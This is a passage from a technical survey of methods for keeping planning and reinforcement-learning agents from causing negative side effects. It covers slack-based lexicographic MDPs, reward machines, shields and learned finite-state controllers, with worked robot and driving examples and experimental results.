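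Most methods nevertheless limit expected cost. The table of representative work in Wachi and colleagues' survey lists about twenty methods that do this, four that limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and two that require the total cost to stay within a limit with probability 1. One reason they give is convenience, since an expected sum of costs has the same form as the expected sum of rewards that a planner already maximises. The planner can therefore multiply the costs by a weight, subtract them from the rewards and solve the result as an ordinary MDP.

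## Giving each action its own penalty

Subtracting weighted costs from the reward changes the function that defines the agent's task, and developers may have good reasons not to change it. The makers of a self-driving car test its model carefully, for instance to make sure that the car yields to pedestrians. If they change the reward whenever someone complains about a new side effect, they may break something that worked, and they have to take the car off the road while they test it again. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) leaves the tested model unchanged. The agent learns a second function, R_N(s,a), which gives a penalty for each action in each state. It then looks for the policy with the lowest total penalty among those that do the task almost as well as possible. The user sets the slack, which is how much worse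 than the best possible policy the agent may do the task.

The agent first gathers examples of penalties, from people's feedback or by exploring in a simulator. It fits a statistical model to them to predict penalties for states it has no examples of, and then plans again. If its state includes the surface type, a few complaints about one rug can be enough to keep it off others. This approach assumes that the agent's tested model is right about the task itself, that side effects appear immediately and correlate with features in the agent's state, and that they are mild enough for the task to come first.

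### Ranking instead of adding

Saisubramanian and colleagues give several reasons for ranking the two objectives rather than combining them in a weighted sum. A weighted sum requires deciding how much time a given amount of dirt is worth, which is hard, and it doesn't guarantee any limit on how much the task will suffer.

The box robot's direct route takes 10 moves and crosses four rug cells, while its detour takes 12 moves. If the penalty for each rug cell equals one move, the robot takes the detour, because avoiding four penalties outweighs two extra moves. With the same penalty, it also takes the detour in a hall where the direct route crosses 40 rug cells and the detour adds 39 moves, so the user has to wait. A slack of three moves allows the first detour and rules out the second, and the user can understand it without knowing how many moves a rug cell is worth.

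This approach is based on the lexicographic MDP, in which a planner handles objectives in order of rank. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, added slack to this model and tested it on semi-autonomous driving. Wray and colleagues point out that a strict ranking can be too rigid, because it rules out even a large reduction in cost if the risk increases slightly. With the task ranked first and no slack, the box robot could not take one extra move to save the rug.

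A constrained MDP minimises time within a limit on dirt, while the lexicographic MDP minimises dirt within a limit on lost time. The difference matters when someone sets a limit without knowing what is possible. On a wall-to-wall carpet, no policy can meet a limit of zero dirty cells, but the fastest policy loses no time, so some policy always meets a limit on lost time. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) proves a general version of this for tasks that end at a goal. If some policy is certain to reach the goal, and every policy that might not reach it has an infinite cost on the task, then there is an optimal policy that reaches the goal.

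Putting the task first makes sense when the side effect is a dirty rug, but it would be a strange choice when the harm is serious. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of ranking but puts safety constraints above performance.

### From a slack to a list of permitted actions

The augmented model has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as the tested model. It adds the penalty R_N as a second objective and a slack δ on the first objective.

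The planner starts by solving the task alone. This gives V₁(s), the lowest expected cost from each state, and Q₁(s,a), the expected cost of taking action a in state s and doing the best thing for the task from then on. The difference Q₁(s,a) − V₁(s) is what the task loses if the agent takes a now. In each state, the planner keeps only the actions for which

Q₁(s,a) − V₁(s) ≤ η, where η = (1 − γ)δ

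and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies each cost by γ for every step of delay. The planner then solves the problem a second time, using only the actions it kept, to find the policy with the lowest expected penalty.

The factor (1 − γ) keeps the total loss within the slack. If the agent loses at most η at every step, its discounted loss over an endless run is at most

η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

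*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves a matching result for agents that learn by trial and error. With a tolerance of τ in each state, they eventually lose at most τ/(1 − γ) on the top objective. So the user's guarantee on the task holds whatever the penalties turn out to be.

### Finding the least slack

A user who wants no side effects at all may not know how much slack that requires. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the minimum by solving the task twice, once with every action available and once without the actions that cause side effects, and taking the difference between the two costs.

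In this small invented grid, the robot is already holding the box, each move costs one unit, and moves always succeed. There is no discounting for now.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| Middle row | start | rug | rug | rug | goal |
| Bottom row | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |

With every action available, the robot pushes the box straight across the rug in 4 moves. The algorithm then disables every move that takes the box onto a rug cell and solves the task again. The robot now has to go up one cell, right four and down one, which takes 6 moves. The least slack is 6 − 4 = 2. If the rug also covered column 3 of the top and bottom rows, the task would have no solution with those moves disabled, and the algorithm would return an infinite slack, meaning that the side effect is unavoidable.

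The answer is the minimum because any policy that never dirties the rug can't use the disabled moves, so it can't be faster than the second solution. But the algorithm needs to know which actions cause side effects, and any errors in the learned penalties lead to errors in the slack.

The algorithm also doesn't weigh the benefit of avoiding the last few side effects against the extra slack required. If two extra moves kept the box off all but one rug cell, and 20 kept it off the rug entirely, the algorithm would return 20. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of an agent that avoids its side effects completely with a slack of 50% of the task's value, but would have a penalty of only three with a slack of 25%. Many users would prefer the smaller slack.

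### What the slack experiments found

The 2022 experiments used two simulated tasks, box pushing and driving, with five 15-by-15 grids for each and γ = 0.95. In box pushing, moving the box over a sensitive surface brings a penalty of 5 or 10, depending on the surface. In driving, a fast move costs one unit and a slow one costs two. Driving fast through a puddle brings a penalty of 10 if pedestrians are nearby and 5 if they aren't.

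The researchers varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the value their algorithm returned, using agents that had learned the penalties from 7,000 queries or from 100 episodes of exploration. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while the average cost of the task hardly changed. The minimum slack needed to avoid side effects was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. They also tested box-pushing grids where side effects were unavoidable. The algorithm returns no finite slack for these grids, so they set it at 15%. Most forms of feedback still reduced the penalty.

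They also compared their method with a weighted sum of the task reward and the penalty. The weighted sum did poorly with learned penalties, regardless of the number of queries used to learn them. It did much better with perfect penalties, sometimes matching an agent that knew all the side effects in advance. This is decent evidence that ranking the objectives is less sensitive to errors in the penalties than adding the objectives is, but it doesn't show that adding them fails when the penalties are correct.

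### When one action needs the whole slack

Srivastava and colleagues, who include two of the method's three inventors, found a case where it fails even with perfect penalties. The robot works in a corridor four cells long and one cell wide, with a rug on the floor. It can't go round the rug, but it can wrap the box in a protective sheet at a cost of 5 units. The slack is also 5 units, so wrapping seems to fit within it.

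The discount factor in this test is 0.99, so the allowance in each state is (1 − 0.99) × 5 = 0.05. Wrapping the box has a cost of 5, a hundred times the allowance, so the planner rules it out before considering the penalties, and the robot dirties the rug. The user would have to raise the slack from 5 to 500 for the robot to wrap the box.

The rule works well when avoiding a side effect takes a little slack at every step. If the robot could protect the rug by moving slightly more slowly throughout, at an extra cost of 0.05 per step, the planner would allow it. But the planner reserves a share of the slack for every future step, whether or not the agent will need it, so it can't allow a single precaution that takes a lot of slack at once.

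The 5-by-3 grid has the same problem. With γ = 0.95, the direct route has a discounted cost of about 3.71 and the detour about 5.30, so the algorithm calculates a minimum slack of about 1.59, exactly enough for the detour. But the per-state rule allows a loss of only a twentieth of that, or 0.08, in each state. The whole loss falls on the first move, when the robot turns away from the goal, so the planner rules that move out. To allow the detour, the user would have to set the slack at about 32. Never delivering the box would lose only about 16, because discounting caps the cost of an endless run at 20.

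This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results. Slowing down for a puddle adds one unit to the trip, which the per-state rule allows only if the slack is at least 20. A trip from corner to corner of a 15-by-15 grid takes 28 moves, so a slack of 15% is only about 4. If the planner had followed the rule as stated, the simulated cars could hardly ever have slowed down. Perhaps the search algorithm, a lexicographic variant of LAO*, applied the slack differently. Some of the improvement may also have required no slack, since a grid usually has many shortest routes and some cross fewer puddles than others. In the larger tests of Srivastava and colleagues, the method still caused side effects on nearly every run, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

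Luis Pineda, Kyle Wray and Shlomo Zilberstein had already shown in 2015 that restricting actions state by state can give results arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the slack. They instead apply the slack once, to the whole task, and Miura and colleagues build on this approach. The planner first finds V₁*, the lowest expected cost of the task from the start. It then minimises the expected penalty while keeping the expected task cost at or below V₁* + δ. Srivastava and colleagues use a single limit of this kind. In the corridor, their robot uses the entire slack to wrap the box and never dirties the rug.

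With one overall slack, the best policy may have to choose at random, as it did under a limit on dirty rug cells. If the user of the 5-by-3 grid allows a slack of one move, again without discounting, the robot takes the detour on half of its runs. Finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Using the overall slack also takes more computation, because the standard way to solve a constrained problem considers every state. Miura and colleagues reduce the work with a heuristic search that considers only states that look relevant. On one simulated racetrack with about 75,000 states, the standard method took between 6 and 15 minutes, while the search always took less than one minute. On another track, the search had to cover more than half of the states and was often no faster than the standard method.

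### Penalties that depend on the past

A better slack rule doesn't help with side effects whose total penalty isn't the sum of a separate penalty for each action. In the two-puddle example with a slack of half a minute, a planner without memory still can't do better than the driver who flips a coin.

Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that their learning method can't handle such cases, and suggest that a person change the surroundings instead, for example by rolling up the rug or moving a table. The agent shows the person sample trajectories of its policy, and the person estimates the penalty for that policy as a whole. The person then picks the change with the largest value of

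(reduction in penalty) − (cost of the change)

and the agent plans again in the new surroundings. If the agent can no longer do its task within its slack, or the side effects don't decrease, the person undoes the change and tries another.

Because the person judges the whole policy, it doesn't matter whether the harm comes from one action or many. Changing the environment can even remove side effects that were unavoidable before, such as dirt on a wall-to-wall carpet. This is sensible in a living room or a warehouse, but the owner of a self-driving car can't fill in the puddles along its route.

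### Several robots at once

When several agents act at once, the joint penalty can also differ from the sum of their individual penalties. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with robots that push boxes in neighbouring rooms, where some of the floor is noisy. One robot on a noisy patch makes a negligible sound, but two robots on noisy patches at the same time make enough noise to incur a penalty of 10.

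As with the splashes, separate penalties can't represent this, because each robot alone does no harm. But the noise is immediate and depends only on the robots' current positions and actions, so the side effect is Markovian for a planner that sees all the robots at once.

The difficulty for such a planner is size. On the smallest grids in the tests, each robot has 25 possible positions and either is or isn't pushing a box, which makes 50 states. Six robots together have 50⁶ states, or more than 15 billion. But only neighbours disturb each other, so Choudhury and colleagues write the joint penalty as a sum over small groups:

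R_N(s,a) = Σ R_l(s_l, a_l)

where s_l and a_l are the states and actions of the robots in group l. A pair of robots has only 2,500 joint states.

Each robot learns its own task separately and uses its slack to narrow its actions to a permitted set, as in the single-agent method. One member of each group keeps a table of the group's expected penalties. At every step, the robots exchange messages to find the combination of permitted actions with the lowest total penalty.

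The researchers compared this with robots that didn't coordinate and instead split each joint penalty equally. In the slack tests with six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects, compared with about 50% for equal splitting. In a separate comparison, the six coordinating robots used an average of 2.6% of their slack, while the robots that split penalties equally used 9.5%. One likely reason is that when two robots each receive half of the penalty, both learn to avoid the noisy floor, even though only one needs to. The largest reduction, about 90%, came with seven robots on larger grids, but the coordinating robots used about 36% of their slack in that case.

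These robots also use the per-state slack rule, which Choudhury and colleagues note is conservative. In another test, robots painting a building had to avoid crowding into narrow corridors. Even with a slack of more than 40% of the task's value, they gave up less than 5% of that value.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) goes back to giving each robot a separate penalty, but calculates it by dividing the joint penalty according to how much each robot contributed to the harm. In its example, people can't use a narrow corridor when several robots move large shelves through it at once.

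The penalty may need to be split unequally for this to work. Suppose that two identical robots would each save a minute by using the corridor. With equal penalties, either both use it or neither does. If only one of them has a large penalty, the other uses the corridor and nobody gets stuck. Unequal penalties can therefore solve this problem, although they couldn't solve the one with two puddles, where the best choice at the second puddle depended on a chance event at the first. To take turns in the corridor, though, each robot would need to know where the other one is.

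Choudhury and colleagues assume that people notice the harm immediately after the joint action. If the neighbours start to mind the noise only after an hour, the penalty can no longer be divided into separate penalties for each robot or each moment. Even with every robot's current position, a planner still can't tell when the hour is up.

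## Recording the relevant past in the state

If the state included a clock, the robots' planner could detect when the hour was up. Many other penalties that depend on history can be handled the same way. The designer writes a rule that identifies the bad histories, and a program adds enough memory to the state to check the rule. Ordinary planning methods then work again. This approach dates from the 1990s, well before researchers studied side effects as a separate topic.

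### Rules about the past

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) consider an agent that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it. The effects of the agent's actions are usually easy to describe as Markovian. The reward is harder to describe this way, because a requested delivery and an unrequested one can end in the same state.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes how, if the state has no record of requests, the robot may learn to always make coffee or never make it, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making it. The car with a fixed penalty per splash had the same problem.

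Bacchus and colleagues write their rules in a temporal logic of the past, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic, such as "previously" (one step ago), "once" (at some point so far) and "since". If G means that the agent has just delivered coffee and C means that someone is asking for it, "G and once C" is true of every delivery that follows a request. A longer rule with "since" is true only of the first such delivery. The designer attaches a number to each rule, negative for a penalty. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers for the rules that are true of the history so far.

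Their algorithm turns this into an ordinary MDP by giving each state a label that summarises the relevant past. It determines what the labels must contain by working backwards. For example, to check the rule "Q is true now and P was true two steps ago" at the next step, the agent must know now whether P was true one step ago. To have that information at the next step too, it must observe whether P is true now. If P and Q are the only facts, there are four original states and 12 labelled ones. States where Q is false need fewer labels, because the rule can't be true there whatever happened two steps ago.

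Bacchus and colleagues prove that the best policy for the labelled MDP is also the best policy for the original problem. But if the rules have a total length of L, the labelled MDP can have up to 2^L times as many states. Some rules need that much memory. To check at every step whether P was true exactly n steps earlier, the agent has to remember whether P was true at each of the last n steps, which gives 2^n possible records. A rule such as "once G" needs only one yes-or-no entry, however long the history is.

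### Machines that follow a rule

Later researchers kept the memory in a separate finite-state controller, a small machine that moves from node to node as events happen. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) translate each rule into its own controller. Their rules apply to finite traces, which are records of runs that end. One rule requires a robot to close each door immediately after opening it, and another requires permission before each entry to a restricted area. To reward a run as a whole, they give the agent an extra action, "stop", and the program checks the rules only after the agent takes it.

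The choice of logic determines which rules a designer can write. The simpler logic, LTLf, can express fewer patterns than regular expressions can, according to *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), which uses such logics to restrain learning agents. LDLf, the logic Brafman and colleagues use, can express every pattern that a regular expression can, such as "an even number of splashes".

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a controller that also outputs the reward. In its example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office, and it breaks any decoration it steps on. The controller starts at one node and moves to another when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the task ends with a reward of 1. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the task ends with no reward, because the designer anticipated this side effect and included it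 in the controller.

A reward machine has a finite number of nodes, so it can't count indefinitely. It can represent a user who tolerates three splashes. It can represent the 25% limit on fast driving through puddles in the test by Srivastava and colleagues only if trips have a maximum length, because tracking the share over ever longer trips would take ever more nodes.

### Two puddles and three nodes

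A product MDP combines the environment and the controller. For the car with two puddles, the controller needs three nodes, "none", "one" and "two", to record the number of splashes so far. The controller starts at "none".

At each step, the car takes an action a in state s and reaches a new state s′, with the same probabilities as before. A labelling function L then marks statements about this transition as true or false. The only statement needed here is "the car has just splashed someone", which L can evaluate from the car's state right after a puddle. If the statement is true, the controller moves from "none" to "one" or from "one" to "two". Otherwise it stays where it is.

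A state of the product MDP is a pair (s,u), where u is the controller's current node. If δ is the function that gives the next node, the transition probabilities are

P(s′,u′ | s,u,a) = T(s,a,s′) if u′ = δ(u, L(s,a,s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on anything before the current step, and neither does the penalty if the designer attaches it to the controller's move from "one" to "two". The joint state is therefore Markovian, so the planner can use the standard method of working backwards from the last decision.

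Suppose the penalty for a second splash is 10 minutes. The table gives the expected minutes saved from each joint state onwards, minus the expected penalty.

| Joint state | Drive fast | Drive slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Second puddle, "none" | 1 | 0 |
| Second puddle, "one" | 1 − 10/2 = −4 | 0 |
| First puddle, "none" | 1 + (1 + 0)/2 = 1.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The planner picks the larger number in each row. This gives the policy of the driver with a memory, who never splashes people twice.

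The designer can also limit the risk directly. In the product MDP, the chance of two splashes is the expected cost when entering node "two" costs 1 and everything else costs 0. A constrained MDP that limits this cost to 12.5% would return the policy that saves 1.75 minutes. No planner could find that policy from the car's own state alone.

The result depends on the labelling function, which *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If the function reported only the car's speed, the controller would count fast passes instead of splashes. Missed splashes would also affect the result. If the car failed to detect one splash in ten, the "safe" policy would splash people twice on 2.5% of trips. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses such detection errors.

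A known rule also helps an agent that learns by trial and error. Suppose the car passes the first puddle without splashing anyone, then splashes someone at the second. The controller moves from "none" to "one" without a penalty. Toro Icarte and colleagues also calculate what would have happened from every other node and add these imagined experiences to the learning data. From "one", the same splash would have led to "two" and a penalty of 10 minutes. The car can then learn to slow down after a splash without ever having splashed people twice on one trip. They prove that this method converges to an optimal policy when used with a standard learning algorithm that keeps a table of values, provided the agent tries every action in every state often enough.

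### Blocking actions with a shield

A large penalty makes the planner avoid a second splash, but an agent that is still learning may try it anyway. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a shield, a separate component that prevents the agent from breaking a stated rule during and after learning. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses.

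The main example is a 100-litre water tank. Opening a valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each change. This last requirement depends on history, since the water level and the valve's position don't show how long ago the valve moved.

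The program that builds the shield combines a controller for the rules with an abstraction, which is a simplified model of everything the environment might do. It treats the combination as a game that the environment wins if the agent breaks a rule. In the tank example, this game has 602 states. The program finds all the states from which the agent can keep to the rules whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that are sure to lead to another such state. The shield therefore doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, and closing the valve when the tank was nearly full would be too late.

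For the two puddles, a shield would enforce the rule "no more than one splash". It would let the car drive fast at the first puddle, because the car can still slow down at the second, but block it from driving fast at the second after a splash. If the shield replaces unsafe actions, the car doesn't need a memory. A car that always chooses to drive fast would save 1.5 minutes on average and never splash people twice. But the shield has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaces.

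*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the guarantee that an agent controlled by a neural network, together with its shield, never violates the rule. This holds however well the agent has learned, provided that the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do, as Alshiekh and colleagues assume. If the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second, which the abstraction excludes, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres in three seconds and flood the floor.

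Any violation of the rule must also become final at a definite moment, as it does with a second splash. The rule "every request for coffee is eventually met" does not meet this condition, because the robot could still comply no matter how long it delays.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the action would create a risk of breaking the rule in some environment consistent with the abstraction. But the size of the risk makes no difference. The shield would block a fast pass after a splash even if the chance of another splash were one in a million, so it can't enforce a tolerance of, say, 12.5%.

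### Rules that nobody wrote

Low and colleagues argue that methods based on temporal logic are unsuitable for negative side effects because these methods need the rule in advance, and a side effect is by definition something that nobody modelled at the design stage. They add that the abstraction requires considerable work from experts, and that a shield built separately from the agent may worsen its policy by limiting its choice of actions.

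A shield makes the agent's policy worse only in some cases. If the rule is strict and the agent can see the shield's current node, it can still find the best policy among those that are sure to keep the rule. In the puddle example, the agent loses nothing under this restriction, since no risk-free policy saves more than 1.5 minutes. The shield does make the policy worse if the user accepts some risk, or if the abstraction is so coarse that it includes dangers the real environment doesn't have.

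The point about needing rules in advance is stronger. One reply is that designers can add a rule once a harm has come to light. In the method of Brafman and colleagues, a new rule adds a controller but leaves the existing MDP's transition probabilities and reward unchanged, which partly answers the worry about changing a tested model. The agent's policy still changes, so its new behaviour needs testing. Each rule also multiplies the number of joint states, so ten rules with three nodes each can make the state space 59,049 times as large.

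Adding rules later is reasonable when the first few incidents do limited damage, as with dirtied rugs and splashed pedestrians, but it is a poor plan for severe harms. It also works only if the labelling function can recognise the event. If the car's sensors and model can't distinguish splashing a pedestrian from passing without a splash, the controller will never leave its first node, even if the designer writes the rule.

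An agent could also learn the rule from records of its runs. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) infers a reward machine while the agent learns its policy, and Srivastava and colleagues learn a controller from trajectories that people have labelled. Nobody has to write the rule by hand, but the data must still differ between good and bad runs. If the car's reward depends only on travel time, a reward machine inferred from it will contain nothing about splashes, however many trips the car makes.

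### Refining a rule automatically

A program might also improve an incomplete rule without help from a person. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a system that changes a specification when an agent fails to learn from it. The designer describes the task as a set of steps, which can follow one another or be alternatives. In each step, the agent must reach one region while staying inside another. If the agent's success rate on a step is below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec samples some of the agent's runs and tries four kinds of change in turn.

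AutoSpec first cuts the target region down to the part around the states that the agent reached, and removes from the safe region the area where runs went wrong. If this isn't enough, it adds a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs. It then tries restricting the step to starting points from which the agent tended to succeed, and finally looks for a detour through other regions in the specification. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. They can't guarantee that AutoSpec will find a useful change whenever one exists, because the general problem is undecidable.

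They tested each change on a navigation task designed to need it.

| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target was a trap | Smaller target region | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path used a dangerous narrow passage | Smaller safe region | 30% | 75% |
| The route was too long to learn in one piece | Waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points could not lead to the goal | Fewer starting points | 40% | 80% |

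In another test, the direct path was blocked, and AutoSpec found an alternative. It also helped a simulated robot arm reach around an invisible wall.

In larger tests with 100 rooms, AutoSpec's effect depended on the learning algorithm. With DIRL, which explores each step of the task thoroughly before going on to the next, AutoSpec raised the success rate from almost zero to about 60%. With randomised layouts, it raised DIRL's success rate from about 20% to about 60% and the average running time from about 240 to 390 seconds. With LSTS, which spreads its exploration over all the steps, the agent never completed some of them, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from and couldn't refine the specification. Even 60% is well below the 99% threshold, which Ambadkar and colleagues deliberately set high to make the effect of each change visible.

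These gains are useful, but they don't address the objection of Low and colleagues, because AutoSpec looks for why the agent fails at the stated task. Even in the test with the narrow passage, the original specification defined what counted as unsafe. A refinement that kept the box robot off the rug would satisfy the theorem, since a robot that goes around the rug still delivers its box. But the robot already succeeds on every run, so nothing would trigger a refinement. If AutoSpec did add a waypoint, it would base it on the midpoints of successful runs, which are on the rug.

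## Learning to judge whole trajectories

AutoSpec learns from runs that succeed or fail at the stated task. Someone watching the box robot could also judge a successful run by the state of the rug afterwards, even if they couldn't say in advance how much dirt is too much. Srivastava et al. and Low et al. both start from this idea. A person sorts finished trajectories by the severity of their side effects, and a program learns to predict the category of unsorted ones.

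Nobody could list all the ways to drive fast through at least k puddles, but people can recognise examples. Low and colleagues add that a category is easier to give than a numerical penalty. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, similarly argue that when a machine is hard to control, it is easier to spot a dangerous pattern in a run than to demonstrate how an expert would have done it. These claims are plausible, but the experiments below do not test whether people can supply such labels. The researchers set the labelling rule themselves and hid it from the learning program, to test whether the program could learn from the labels.

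### Controller-assisted safe planning

Srivastava and colleagues call their method controller-assisted safe planning. It uses a finite-state controller like the ones designers write by hand, except that it moves between nodes probabilistically and a program learns the probabilities.

At each step, the labelling function gives an observation, which is a list of statements marked true or false. The car's four statements are that it is in a puddle with pedestrians nearby, that it is in a puddle without them, that it is driving fast, and that it has arrived. On observation i, the controller moves from node m to node n with probability δ(n | m, i). It outputs a blank at every step until the trip ends. The controller then moves to a terminal node and outputs category c with probability ω(c | m, i), where m is the node it has just left and i is the last observation.

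To collect examples, the researchers run the best policy for the task with some random actions mixed in. Each example consists of a sequence of observations and one category for the whole trajectory. The examples don't include the controller's nodes, because these exist only in the model. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with a hidden part, deals with this by alternating between two steps. It first uses the current δ and ω to calculate how likely the controller was to be at each node at each moment, given the observations and the final category. It then resets the probabilities to match these estimates:

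δ(n | m, i) = (expected moves from m to n on i) / (expected moves out of m on i)

ω(c | m, i) = (expected trips in category c that end from m on i) / (expected trips that end from m on i)

Suppose that ten trips with one splash each have the label "bad", and ten trips without a splash have the label "fine". The controller starts every trip at node A, can move to node B only on a splash, and never goes back. The initial guess is a 50% chance of moving to B on a splash, with a 40% chance of the label "bad" for trips that end from A and 60% for trips that end from B. For a bad trip, the probability that the controller had moved to B is then

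(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The method therefore counts six of the ten bad trips as ending from B and four as ending from A. In the new estimates, every trip that ends from B is bad, as are 4 of the 14 that end from A. The chance of moving to B on a splash is now 60%, and two more rounds raise that chance to 84% and then 97%. Node B now records that there has been a splash, although only whole trips were labelled.

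### The linear program

Once it has a controller, the agent plans in the product MDP, whose states pair the environment's state s with the controller's node u. The probability of a bad category is a complicated function of the policy, so the planner works with frequencies instead. Let y(u,s,a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in joint state (u,s), where later steps count for less because of the discount factor γ. The planner maximises the expected reward for the task,

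Σ r(s,a) y(u,s,a),

subject to several constraints, all of them linear in y. The first is

Σ y(u′,s′,a) = b₀(u′,s′) + γ Σ P(u′,s′ | u,s,a) y(u,s,a)

for every joint state (u′,s′), where the sum on the left runs over actions and b₀ is the probability of starting there. It makes the visits to each joint state equal the starts plus the discounted arrivals. Together with the requirement that no y is negative, this ensures that some policy could produce these frequencies.

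The next constraint calculates how often each category occurs:

y(c) = Σ y(u,s,a) Σ P(u⊥,s′ | u,s,a) ω(c | u, L(s,a,s′))

Here u⊥ is the terminal node and L is the labelling function. The formula adds up the discounted probability of every way in which a trip can end and receive category c. The user then sets a tolerance threshold α_c for each category, and the program requires

y(c) ≤ α_c.

The last constraint is the slack ζ, a single limit on the loss for the whole task:

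V* − Σ r(s,a) y(u,s,a) ≤ ζ

where V* is the expected value of the best policy that ignores side effects. From the solution, the agent reads off its policy by dividing y(u,s,a) by the total for all actions in the same joint state.

In the two-puddle example, a second splash can only follow a fast pass at the second puddle from node "one". Without discounting, the frequency of that action is zero for the driver with a memory and 1/4 for the driver who tosses a coin. That driver reaches the second puddle with one splash on half of the trips and goes fast on half of those. Half of these fast passes cause a splash, which gives the 12.5% chance of two splashes calculated earlier.

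Because the program already maximises the task's reward, the slack never changes which policy it picks. If the best policy within the tolerance thresholds loses more than ζ, though, the program returns nothing. For example, on a wall-to-wall carpet with no way to protect it, a robot could avoid bad labels by wandering forever and never finishing a trip, but its loss would exceed any reasonable slack.

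### How well the controller predicts

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on box pushing and driving, both on 15-by-15 grids. The controller learned from 75 trajectories for box pushing and 300 for driving, where trips are longer and the rule is more complex. The researchers then measured its accuracy on 305 other trajectories for box pushing and 1,155 for driving.

| Nodes | Accuracy, box pushing | Accuracy, driving |
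|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 69.0% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| 8 | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| 9 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

They chose the smallest controllers with an accuracy of about 90%, which have eight nodes for box pushing and seven for driving. Both do about equally well on all three categories.

These accuracies are probably a little too high. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (Srivastava, 2023), a master's thesis on the same work, reports that the program learned each controller ten times from random starting values and kept the one that was most accurate on the test set. With 305 test trajectories, chance moves a measured accuracy of 90% by nearly two percentage points either way, so picking the best of ten could add two or three points. The thesis also reports that planning for the driving task got worse with nine nodes because the controller had overfitted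 its training data.

Learning from 75 examples is impressive, but the labelling function already provides much of the information the controller needs. The designer has to decide that puddles, pedestrians and speed are worth reporting before the controller can learn how they combine. This takes less knowledge than writing the rule, because the designer doesn't need to know about the 25% limit. However, a designer who never thought about puddles would leave them out of the labelling function.

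### Side effects after planning

After planning, the researchers ran each policy 10,000 times. In box pushing, dirtying up to 25% of the rug counts as a mild side effect, and dirtying more counts as severe. They set the tolerance for both categories to zero and compared the method with the ranked objectives of *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, which penalises each action separately. The version in the table had a perfect model of the side effects.

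| Task | Method | Slack | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | Task alone | – | 2% | 95% |
| Box pushing | Ranked objectives | 20% or 25% | 3% | 95% |
| Box pushing | Controller | 15% | no solution | no solution |
| Box pushing | Controller | 20% or 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Driving | Task alone | – | 0% | 100% |
| Driving | Ranked objectives | 15% to 25% | 0% | 99% |
| Driving | Controller | 15% to 25% | 0% | 0% |

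The table leaves out the box-pushing result for ranked objectives with 15% slack, which Srivastava and colleagues report as 95% mild and 2% severe. The two figures were probably swapped, since more slack should not make the side effects worse.

A count of zero in 10,000 runs is strong evidence that the true rate is below about 0.03%. It is also better than the controller's accuracy would suggest. The controller was trained on runs close to the original policy, while the planner looks for quite different ones, so the planner could easily have found a policy that the controller wrongly predicts to be harmless, but it didn't in these tests. In a separate test with Markovian side effects and a four-node controller, the car did cause side effects on 0.05% of runs despite a tolerance of zero.

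The program may have found no solution for box pushing at 15% slack because an imperfect controller gives even a clean trip a small probability of a bad label, which zero tolerance does not allow. Another set of tests, with tolerances between 10% and 30%, suggests that a clean policy did exist within that slack. Srivastava gives the slack in these tests as 15%, and the 2023 paper reports that the robot with the eight-node controller avoided all side effects. If both accounts are right, they rule out the more obvious explanation, that the best clean policy loses between 15% and 20% of the task's value. That explanation is otherwise plausible because the robot can wrap the box at a cost of 5, which is between 15% and 20% of any total from 25 to 33, about right for crossing a 15-by-15 grid.

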